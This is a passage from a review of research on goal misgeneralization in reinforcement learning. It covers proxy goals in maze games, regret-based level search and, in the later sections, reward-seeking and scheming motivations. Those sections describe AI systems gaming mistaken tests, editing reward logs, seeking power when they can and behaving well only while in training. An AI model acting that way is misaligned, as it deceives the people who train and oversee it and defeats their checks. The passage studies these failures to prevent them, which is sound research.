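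Shah and colleagues found a similar failure caused by short training episodes. In their game, an agent earned a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, so shields were almost always worth having. When an agent trained on these episodes played for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200, because they had experienced the game without monsters. The situations missing from the short episodes came later in the same game, so even a large number of extra 25-step episodes would have supplied few of them.

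In all four games, varying the layout made the agents competent but did not correct their goals. In the three games where researchers tried a remedy, it helped to vary whatever had made the proxy lead to reward, such as the position of the coin or the presence of monsters.

### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also tested a case in which position could not serve as a proxy. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Both choices were consistent with its training, because the goal had always been a yellow line.

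Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found two problems with interpreting this as a general preference for colour. First, the agent sees a shrunken version of the screen, and the shrinking made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In many trials, the agent may have chosen the only object it could see.

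They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained over 1,000 agents. Most agents trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents had learned to find the goal in the red grid and others in the green. An agent that relied on the green grid would still detect a green line, and its choice would look like a preference for shape.

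A further test partly supported this explanation. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the choice between a red and a green line split roughly evenly, and each agent's choice there explained 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. But the explanation is incomplete, because agents trained on a red line against black could find it in only one grid and still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain this result.

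The agents within each group differed only in their *random seed*, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. The same training procedure could therefore produce equally skilled agents that pursued different things. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

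Langosco and colleagues left open which proxies agents are most likely to learn, and noted that the answer could help developers choose what to vary. Brown and Young studied this question with 298 agents in small mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. In 190 cases, the training also included a *distractor*, an object that earned no reward. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 mazes per pair. Some of the 24 objects had colours or shapes that had never been goals.

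The scores described in the first section, which correctly predicted 89.7% of the held-back pairs (leaving out near-ties), revealed three regularities:

- **Salience.** Agents generalized more by shape than by colour, on average. The cross was the strongest feature and black, which was also the colour of the walls, the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects.
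- **Persistence.** An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned anything in the second stage.
- **Blocking.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

Brown and Young explain these regularities with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers $w$, and simulates how training changes them. An object is a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros that records its colour and shape. Its value $v$ to the agent, and the probability that the agent reaches it when it is the only object in the maze, are

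$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,\qquad P=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

The matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. Simulated training adjusts $w$ to make the agent reach its goal more often, and stops when the value of the goal object, with features $\phi_g$, reaches a fixed level $1/\tau$. If training runs to completion without a distractor, the result is

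$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw}{\|S^\top\phi_g\|^2}\;S^\top\phi_g$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the goal should have and the value it already has. Training closes this gap by adding value to the goal's features, and more salient features get a larger share.

A simplified case shows how this produces persistence and blocking. Suppose all features are equally salient, do not affect one another, and start at zero, and the target value is 1.

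| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross therefore starts the second stage worth 0.5, because it is red. The remaining half of the target value is split equally between red and cross, so cross gets 0.25. Diamond stays at 0.5 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If the two goals shared no feature, the second would start from zero and the order would not matter. Brown and Young likewise saw strong effects of order only when the goals shared a feature.

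More salient features receive more of the value. In the fitted model, the cross has a strength of 8.9 and red 4.5, so the cross receives about two-thirds of the value when an agent trains on a red cross. The diamond's strength is 3.5, so red receives the larger share when an agent trains on a red diamond.

The method has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young fitted them on three-quarters of the training histories, then used them to predict the behaviour of the remaining agents. The table shows the divergence between predicted and observed frequencies.

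| Basis of the prediction | Error on held-out agents |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.207 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| Full method | 0.153 |

Earlier training clearly matters, since leaving it out increases the error by about a third. The order of the stages adds very little on average, though it can matter a great deal for particular pairs of goals. In 87.7% of pairs without a near-tie, the full method, fitted to all the data, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered accuracy to 79.0%, so part of the method's success comes from predicting when an agent will fail to reach anything.

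### Why did shape win here?

Brown and Young's agents favoured shape and Langosco and colleagues' favoured colour, but the two results may not conflict. The line in the earlier test by Langosco and colleagues was often invisible, which biased that test against shape. Brown and Young drew each object 16 pixels wide, large enough for the network to detect its outline. They also averaged over many objects, while the earlier test compared one line with one gem, and their results with a diamond show that agents can favour a strong colour over a weak shape. The two studies also used different networks. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

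The disagreement is a reason to doubt general rules such as "agents prefer colour". How salient a feature is depends on how the agent receives its images, what else is in the scene and which alternatives the experimenters offer.

### What the experiments add to the theory

The theory of invariance can be used to work out which proxies a set of environments can rule out, but it is much less useful for predicting which of the remaining proxies a system will learn. In these games, that depended on salience, earlier training and sometimes chance. Two developers who train on the same environments in a different order could therefore get agents with different goals.

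Brown and Young's equations also suggest what a distinguishing environment has to contain once an agent has learned a proxy. When a distractor is present, each step of simulated training changes $w$ in proportion to

$$(1-P_g)\,S^\top\phi_g-P_d\,S^\top\phi_d$$

Here $P_g$ and $P_d$ are the probabilities that the agent reaches the goal and the distractor, and $\phi_d$ are the distractor's features. We again assume that features do not affect one another. A feature that only the distractor has then loses value. The value of a feature that both objects have changes in proportion to $1-P_g-P_d$, the probability that the agent reaches neither. This probability is close to zero for a competent agent, so the shared feature stops gaining value but does not lose any.

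To make an agent stop pursuing red, the goal itself would therefore sometimes have to be another colour, because adding worthless red objects next to a red goal would not be enough. Moving the coin in CoinRun is equivalent, because it leaves the right-hand end worthless and puts the reward somewhere else. This is an inference from the model, but the model does seem to handle distractors well. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained without distractors, its error on agents trained with them was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for assuming equal chances.

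It is uncertain how far these findings apply to larger systems. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages of training. They also modeled an object's value as the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complicated goals. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The shares that were enough, such as 2% of coins, also come from games with one obvious proxy.

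Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, relying on the large number of similar training histories to average out the effects of chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show why the seed matters for individual agents, and they warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold if its developers retrained it with another seed. They could check whether an explanation held by training hundreds of copies of a small agent, but this would be infeasible for a frontier model.

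## Can training find the environments that separate the goal from its proxies?

In the games above, the researchers knew which proxy to look for and could build levels that exposed it. Developers of a new system often won't know which proxy it has learned, so they would need to search for such levels automatically. One method looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable reward. In small grid worlds, it has worked even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the proxy. It is less reliable when nobody can calculate the best attainable reward, and it cannot find environments that the developers cannot build.

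### Choosing environments to reveal a goal

Earlier work on a related problem, *inverse reinforcement learning*, shows how much the choice of environments can help. A learner watches a demonstrator, assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, and tries to infer the reward behind the behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions may fit what the learner sees in a single environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner choose a series of environments and watch the same demonstrator in each.

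Some ambiguity remains whatever the learner tries. Rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision in any environment. A demonstrator who finds everything equally rewarding could also act just like someone with real preferences, so no experiment can rule out indifference. The rest of the ambiguity arises because the demonstrator never had to make a revealing choice, and further environments can remove it.

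Suppose each of $d$ states has a reward for arriving there, and the learner can choose where every action leads. The rewards are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Amin and Singh prove that, unless the demonstrator is indifferent, the learner can find every reward to within $\epsilon$ using a number of environments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$.

The learner first finds the best state by a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator choose between staying in one and moving to its partner. A single environment can contain all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. In every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $p$ and to the best one otherwise. The demonstrator is indifferent when the state's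 reward is $1-p$, and the learner approximates that value by binary search, for all states at once. With 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, each of the three steps takes about seven environments, so the total is about 21.

Real experimenters have less control. In a simulated test by Amin and Singh, the learner could only place walls in a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. With the best single maze they found, the error was above 5. It fell to 0.97 after 25 random mazes, and to 0.27 after 25 mazes picked by the learner to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, perhaps because mazes of that type could reveal nothing more. A sequel, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses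 several tasks to resolve the same ambiguity, with the aim of generalizing to new tasks.

### Why a trained agent is different

Amin and Singh's demonstrator has one fixed reward and pursues it optimally in every environment, but trained agents only approximate this. The scores that Brown and Young gave to objects predicted their agents' choices fairly well, so these agents behaved roughly as if they had one fixed reward and sometimes made mistakes. The agent Mini and colleagues studied fits this description less well, since it went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

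Training in a new environment may also change the agent's preferences, whereas a demonstrator's reward stays the same from one experiment to the next. The theorem is therefore a better guide to testing a finished agent than to training one. During training, developers already know which reward they want the agent to pursue, and the most useful environments are those where the agent currently loses a lot of that reward.

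### Average reward or worst-case regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose a remedy based on this idea. A *level* is one fully specified version of a game. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal, and *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The most dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

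Ordinary training pursues *maximum expected value*, the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative is *minimax expected regret*. It imagines an adversary who sees the agent's policy and picks the mix of levels where the policy's regret is highest, and it looks for the policy that keeps this worst case as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

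Here $\theta$ is a level, $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the intended return of policy $\pi$ in that level. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so both of the paper's main theorems allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

- **Theorem 1.** If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, but pursues the proxy optimally at deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the intended return there.
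- **Theorem 2.** Every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ at deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

For example, let the tolerance be 0.02, let 1% of training levels be distinguishing, and let every deployment level be distinguishing with $C=0.8$. A policy that pursues the proxy instead of the intended goal loses nothing on 99% of training levels and at most 1 on the others. Its average training loss is at most 0.01, so ordinary training may stop at this policy, but it loses more than 0.8 at deployment. The adversary would present only distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret is over 40 times the tolerance, so training under the minimax objective would have to continue.

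Theorem 2 holds because the adversary could have picked the deployment mix, so regret there cannot exceed the worst case. Since the policy observes which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. The optimal worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$. If the adversary finds only a mix whose regret is within $\delta$ of the worst case, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\delta$.

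Theorem 1 shows that ordinary training *can* fail, but not how often it will. Ordinary training gives more protection as distinguishing levels become more common. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and average regret across all levels is at most $\varepsilon$, then average regret on the distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this bound gives no protection when the share is 1%, but it limits regret to 0.2 when the share is 10% and to 0.04 when it is half. The bound carries over to deployment only if the distinguishing levels there resemble those in training.

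### How the search works

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced the use of regret to generate training levels. Its method, PAIRED, trains two agents alongside a program that builds levels. The program learns to maximize the gap between the second agent's best score and the first agent's average score on the same level.

A simpler adversary would look for levels where the agent scores badly, but the easiest way to ensure a bad score is to make the level unsolvable. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in a maze game, in most runs about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable, and the agents did poorly even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret, because no policy could have done better on it.

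Their main experiments compare three methods:

1. *Domain randomization* is ordinary training. Each round draws new levels from the fixed mix, and the agent plays them and learns from the results.
2. *Robust prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, the agent plays new levels from the mix without learning, and the program estimates its regret and stores the levels where it is highest. In other rounds, the agent trains on stored levels and the program updates their estimates.
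3. *ACCEL* adds a step to PLR. After each round of training on stored levels, it makes 12 small random edits to each of them, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point, and keeps the edited copies if the agent's regret on them is high.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes how PLR samples stored levels. PLR favours levels with high estimated regret and levels whose estimates are old, because the agent has changed since they were made. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that PLR only selects among levels the generator has already produced, whereas ACCEL can make new ones. According to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), ACCEL leads to a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary could do better by changing its strategy.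 A real training run is not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

Both search methods need the best attainable return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of getting it. Their *oracle* calculates it exactly, for example from the shortest path to the goal. Their *max-latest* estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has earned in the level and subtracts its latest average return.

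The second method requires no knowledge of the game, but it can miss the levels that separate the goal from its proxy. If an agent always walks past the cheese it should collect, its highest and latest returns are both zero, so its estimated regret is also zero, just as it would be on an unsolvable level. The search can't distinguish the two kinds of level until the agent has reached the cheese by accident at least once.

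### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves through a maze, and varied the share of distinguishing training levels from 0.001% to 10%. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
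| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on levels that did not separate the goal from the proxy and competently pursued the proxy on levels that did, so they had not failed to learn the game. The thresholds also show that 2%, though enough in CoinRun, is not a general rule.

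The search methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the oracle did best, succeeding in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The experimenters' settings imply that, at that lowest share, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels in a full run of one of the cheese games. Ordinary training would have used each of them once, but ACCEL could store them and make many variations.

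Longer training was a poor substitute for the search methods. In Cheese on a Dish, extending ordinary training beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually eliminated misgeneralization at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the search methods had achieved in 200 million. The search methods took about twice as long per training step, which is small compared with the 7.5-fold difference in steps.

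The search also made the agents less sensitive to how salient the proxy was. The agent in Cheese on a Dish received the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When it received each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust. More copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the search methods. The copies apparently made the proxy easier to learn but didn't stop the adversary from detecting the resulting regret.

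The researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 squares in one maze and found that agents from some of the search methods still failed at certain positions, although they succeeded at others. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had cheese only in a limited region near the corner, while the test levels could have it anywhere. Ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region, and the search methods did well only in some cases.

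The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in this game had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent was unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. The estimated regret on those levels was therefore low, and the adversary did not select them more often. The same estimate harmed PLR less. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom was a disadvantage here because it allowed the biased estimate to distort the search more.

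No method could find distinguishing levels when the training mix had none and the edits could not create any. When edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the mix. But, as with randomization, somebody had to decide that the cheese's position was worth varying.

### Better estimates of regret

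Regret is still hard to estimate in larger tasks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimation a fundamental challenge, because it can steer the search towards levels where the agent fails by chance, or away from levels it could learn from. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also finds that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. It proposes a new estimate and a generator that gets more frequent feedback on the levels it builds. Together, they consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

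Other researchers have moved away from regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by *learnability*, which favours those the agent solves only some of the time. *PACE* (2026) objects that regret measures what an agent could learn in principle, which leads PAIRED to pick levels that are too hard for the agent's current stage. PACE instead uses a signal of actual learning progress. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare. These objections are sensible if the aim is to teach skills quickly, but correcting a goal may require different levels. An agent that reliably ignores the cheese never solves a distinguishing level, so learnability would give that level a low score, just as the max-latest estimate does.

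Some newer work still uses regret. *SPADE* (2026) generates executable environments and uses a hint-based form of regret to find tasks at the edge of a system's abilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that the regret-based approach should improve as AI systems do, since a more capable adversary could find or construct rarer failures. That is plausible for the search itself, but the approach would still require knowing how much intended reward was attainable in each situation, which may become harder to judge as tasks become more complex.

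### What the guarantee takes for granted

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train agents on distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and point to simulators and learned world models as ways to produce a very wide range of situations. The assumption is reasonable for a maze, but it is harder to see how developers could, for example, safely give an agent a real opportunity to take control of its own training.

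The reward must also be correct in those levels, though it may be least reliable in unusual situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an agent that labels pieces of code. Reporting the truth and predicting what a human engineer would say are equally good policies on code the engineer can judge correctly. Code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice would separate the two, but the engineer cannot label it correctly.

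Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent can tell which level it is in. Suppose two levels look identical until the agent opens one of two doors, and the cheese is behind the left door in one level and the right door in the other. If the agent gets only one try, it can only guess, with a regret of 0.5. The adversary can always choose these levels, so reducing regret below 0.5 elsewhere does not improve the worst case. A policy that loses 0.4 by following a proxy in other levels could still be optimal under the minimax objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such games, which adds this unavoidable regret to the tolerance, minus any part that is also unavoidable at deployment. They suggest refining the objective so that training keeps reducing regret in the other levels.

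A small regret may not mean a safe outcome either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that the distance from the best possible result does not show whether an agent did good or harm. It proposes comparing the agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Suppose the best attainable return is 1 and the agent earns 0.98. If the return without the agent would have been 0.5, it has been very useful, but if that return would have been 0.99, it has made things worse. Regret is also an average over what might happen in a level, so a 2% chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain loss of 0.02.

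Finally, Theorem 2 applies only if deployment stays within the set of levels that the adversary can choose from. The linear theorem on invariance instead requires more training environments than there are varying features. Theorem 2 has no such requirement because, if the reward is correct, one level where a proxy does badly is enough to give high regret to any policy that follows the proxy there. But the linear theorem has a stronger guarantee. Once its condition holds, the best solution does not use the proxies in new environments either, even if they behave in ways they never did in training.

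Theorem 2 gives no such guarantee for levels that the adversary cannot reach. A policy that switched to the proxy on all of those levels would still have zero regret on the levels the adversary can reach. The theorem therefore guarantees how the agent behaves on the reachable levels, but not which goal it is pursuing.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a language model with a failure of this type. Each task carried a marker for its year. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks did not help with the 2027 ones. Developers could find this problem by changing the marker, but they could not do the same for real future tasks if a model recognized them by events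 that had not yet happened when it was trained.

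## Which unintended goals earn reward in every training environment?

Reward-seeking is the clearest example of an unintended goal that would survive training in every environment developers could build. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the reward process as itself a proxy, meaning that a system may learn to pursue what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. The *grader* is whatever sets the reward, such as a person, a set of software tests or another AI model. Changing the training environment cannot separate the grader's verdict from the reward, because they are the same thing.

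### When the grader makes mistakes

Training favours reward-seeking over the intended goal when the grader is sometimes wrong, but favours neither when the grader is always right. Suppose 5% of a coding agent's tasks include a mistaken test that only incorrect code can pass. An agent that always writes correct code earns the reward on 95% of tasks, while an agent that writes whatever the tests accept earns it on all of them.

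The remedies discussed so far could then make misgeneralization worse. Tasks with mistaken tests distinguish the two goals, but they penalize the intended one. A regret-based search would select these tasks because correct code falls furthest short of the best attainable reward there. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) would fail for a different reason. If 2% of the tests are mistaken in one collection of code and 10% in another, the relation between correct code and reward differs between the collections, while the relation between passing the tests and reward stays the same. IRM would therefore treat correctness as the varying feature. Both conclusions are inferences from how the methods define regret and invariance, not experimental results.

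### The behavioral selection model

The *behavioral selection model*, which Barzdukas and colleagues credit to Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), is a way to work out which goals training favours. It treats an AI system's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its behaviour. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions lead to reward. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about a particular result. That result can be as large as gaining long-term power or as small as closing a bracket. Both "motivation" and "goal" are used only to describe behaviour.

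The main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a second AI system that judges its answers. In simplified form, the causal graph is:

$$\text{actions}\to\text{tests passed and reward-model score}\to\text{reward}\to\text{influence in deployment}\to\text{later outcomes}$$

"Influence in deployment" means that the pattern still shapes how the system behaves once people are using it. A motivation's *fitness* is how much the actions of an agent with that motivation would increase the motivation's own influence. To estimate fitness, and so how strongly training favours the motivation, one predicts those actions and follows the arrows from them.

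Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log files where developers record its reward. The reward determines the number, so changing the number alone doesn't reinforce any behavior. Training still strongly selects for this motivation as long as the agent's best way to raise the number is to earn the reward. Training stops selecting for it if the agent learns to edit the files.

Three kinds of motivation have the highest possible fitness in this graph:

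| Motivation | What it pursues | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward | Probably continues to do whatever training would reinforce |
| Scheming | A later outcome that requires influence, such as long-term power | Tries to gain power when it can |
| A mixture of narrow motivations | Several earlier causes of reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble behaviour in training |

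Wanting correct code is not on the list, because in this example some of the tests are mistaken.

Fitness-seeking includes several different goals. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, distinguishes an agent that wants reward for the whole *episode* (all the actions that share a reward) from one that wants only its current action reinforced. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. The two agents then behave identically, so they can't be distinguished by varying such episodes. The difference could matter later, because an agent that cares only about its current action has less reason to cooperate in a long plan.

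Varied training should make mixtures of narrow motivations less likely, because a mixture needs a suitable motivation for every new kind of task. When an agent has no narrow motivation for a task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens the general motivation that led it to do so. Similarly, language models learn general patterns because these help with far more text than memorized passages do. However, the incentives have to vary. A million coding tasks that share one set of scoring rules may require only two narrow motivations, one for passing tests and one for getting a high score from the reward model.

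Training on more kinds of task makes it harder for a model to succeed by following narrow proxies, but the general goals that still earn reward include reward-seeking and scheming as well as the intended one. This weakens the hope that varied training will prevent goal misgeneralization.

The model's proponents do not expect real systems to be maximally fit. They treat fitness like evidence in Bayesian reasoning, to be combined with how likely each motivation was beforehand. Developers also test systems between training and release, so a motivation that earns full reward but looks bad in those tests may never reach deployment. According to a later clarification, the model also leaves out processes that could matter more than selection by reward. AI systems may come to reflect on and revise their motivations, or pass ideas to one another through shared memory.

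### A critical number of environments

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about diversity into a toy model. In each environment $i$, the system either reasons about how to get reward, with probability $p_i$, or uses a *local* strategy that involves no such reasoning. The two strategies score $a_i$ and $b_i$ on average, so the expected reward is

$$R_i=p_i\,a_i+(1-p_i)\,b_i$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1 and depend on hidden numbers that training can change: $p_i=\sigma(z_i)$, $a_i=\sigma(x_i)$ and $b_i=\sigma(y_i)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, the hidden numbers change at these rates:

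$$\dot z_i=\alpha_z\sum_j C^z_{ij}\;p_j(1-p_j)(a_j-b_j)$$

$$\dot x_i=\alpha_x\sum_j C^x_{ij}\;p_j\,a_j(1-a_j)$$

$$\dot y_i=\alpha_y\sum_j C^y_{ij}\;(1-p_j)\,b_j(1-b_j)$$

In the first equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common when it scores better than the local strategy. In the other two, the system gets better at each strategy in proportion to how often it uses that strategy. The constants $\alpha$ are *learnabilities*, which set how fast each quantity changes. $C_{ij}$ measures *transfer*, or how much training in environment $j$ affects environment $i$.

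A simplified case can be solved by hand. Suppose there are $N$ similar environments, the learnabilities are equal, reasoning about reward always scores 1, and the local strategy starts at 0.5. The habit of reasoning about reward transfers fully between environments, while local skill does not transfer at all. Dividing the first equation by the third gives

$$\frac{dz}{dy}=\frac{N\,p}{b}$$

Reward-seeking therefore spreads $N$ times as fast, relative to local learning, as it would in a single environment. Integrating this equation gives the number of environments at which reward-seeking accounts for half of all attempts by the time local skill reaches 99%:

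| Share of attempts that are reward-seeking at the start | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 180 |
| 0.01% | 1,792 |

With a starting share of 0.1% and only one environment, the share would still be about 0.1% when local skill reached 99%. By then, there would be little left to gain from reward-seeking. Each tenfold drop in the starting share raises the critical number about tenfold. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern, with the critical number falling roughly on a straight line when plotted against the starting share on logarithmic scales.

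The result is very sensitive to how much local skills transfer between environments. If 1% of each improvement in local skill carried over to every other environment, the factor $N$ would become $N/(0.99+0.01N)$, which never exceeds 100. A starting share of 0.1% requires a factor of about 180, so no number of environments would be enough. If local skills transferred as well as reward-seeking did, diversity would make no difference.

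The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments, with less transfer between those that differ more. Reward-seeking again became more common as diversity increased, provided it scored better on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. It assumes that getting better at one strategy does not help with the other, that the effects of different environments simply add up, that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that one number captures the tendency to seek reward. The post therefore presents the link between diversity and reward-seeking as a hypothesis, and suggests testing it on language models whose skills and transfer researchers can measure or set.

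Commenters on the post raise two further problems. Reasoning about reward may have a disadvantage that the equations leave out, and reward-seeking is not the only thing that transfers widely, since arithmetic probably does too. The second problem seems more serious, because the model treats everything except reward-seeking as local, including a general habit of doing what the user asked. If that habit transfers as well as reward-seeking does, varied training could strengthen it just as much.

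Measurements on language models support the hypothesis only weakly. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking tended to rise during one of OpenAI's training runs, and Yudelson and Ivanov found more of it in models they had trained on diverse coding environments with exploitable rewards, but neither result isolates the effect of diversity.

### A feature that never changes during training

Every episode that affects a system's weights is, by definition, a training episode, so the feature "being in training" has the same value throughout the training data, however varied the environments are. Let $T=1$ in training and $T=0$ afterwards, and write the policy as $\pi(x,T)$, where $x$ is everything else the system observes. Reward during training depends only on $\pi(x,1)$, so two policies that agree when $T=1$ earn the same reward, even if they behave in opposite ways when $T=0$.

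This is an inference from the identifiability results, which were not applied to training itself. It corresponds to the case $\gamma=0$ for a single feature, where the environments are copies of one another and more data does not help.

Developers can vary the *signs* of being in training by using realistic files, dates and users in training tasks, so that a system can't easily tell these tasks from real use. A system that can't detect $T$ can't act on it. But developers can't train on an example with $T=0$, because training on it would make $T=1$. Training that continues after release extends the range of situations in which the system earns reward but doesn't remove this limit.

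Many features are constant in training, and most of them are harmless. An agent that learned to stack boxes before 2027 has no reason to stop when the year changes. Being in training is also a constant feature, but some motivations give a system a reason to behave differently outside it. A reward-seeker behaves well to earn a grade, which may not exist outside training, and a schemer behaves well until it has an opportunity worth taking.

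Barzdukas and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment than the one with year markers, in which a feature took a value absent from training. They taught a small language model to answer quiz questions in one of two roles. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. In a larger version with six labels and twenty roles, training on three of the labels cut accuracy on the other three to zero. Because the researchers had built the roles into the model beforehand, the experiment shows only that this failure is possible.

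It is hard to predict what a reward-seeker would do with no grader present. Redwood Research considers it plausible that such an agent would act as though it were still in training, because it could not rule that out. Its behaviour might then stay much the same while it was unsure.

### Does reward have to become a goal?

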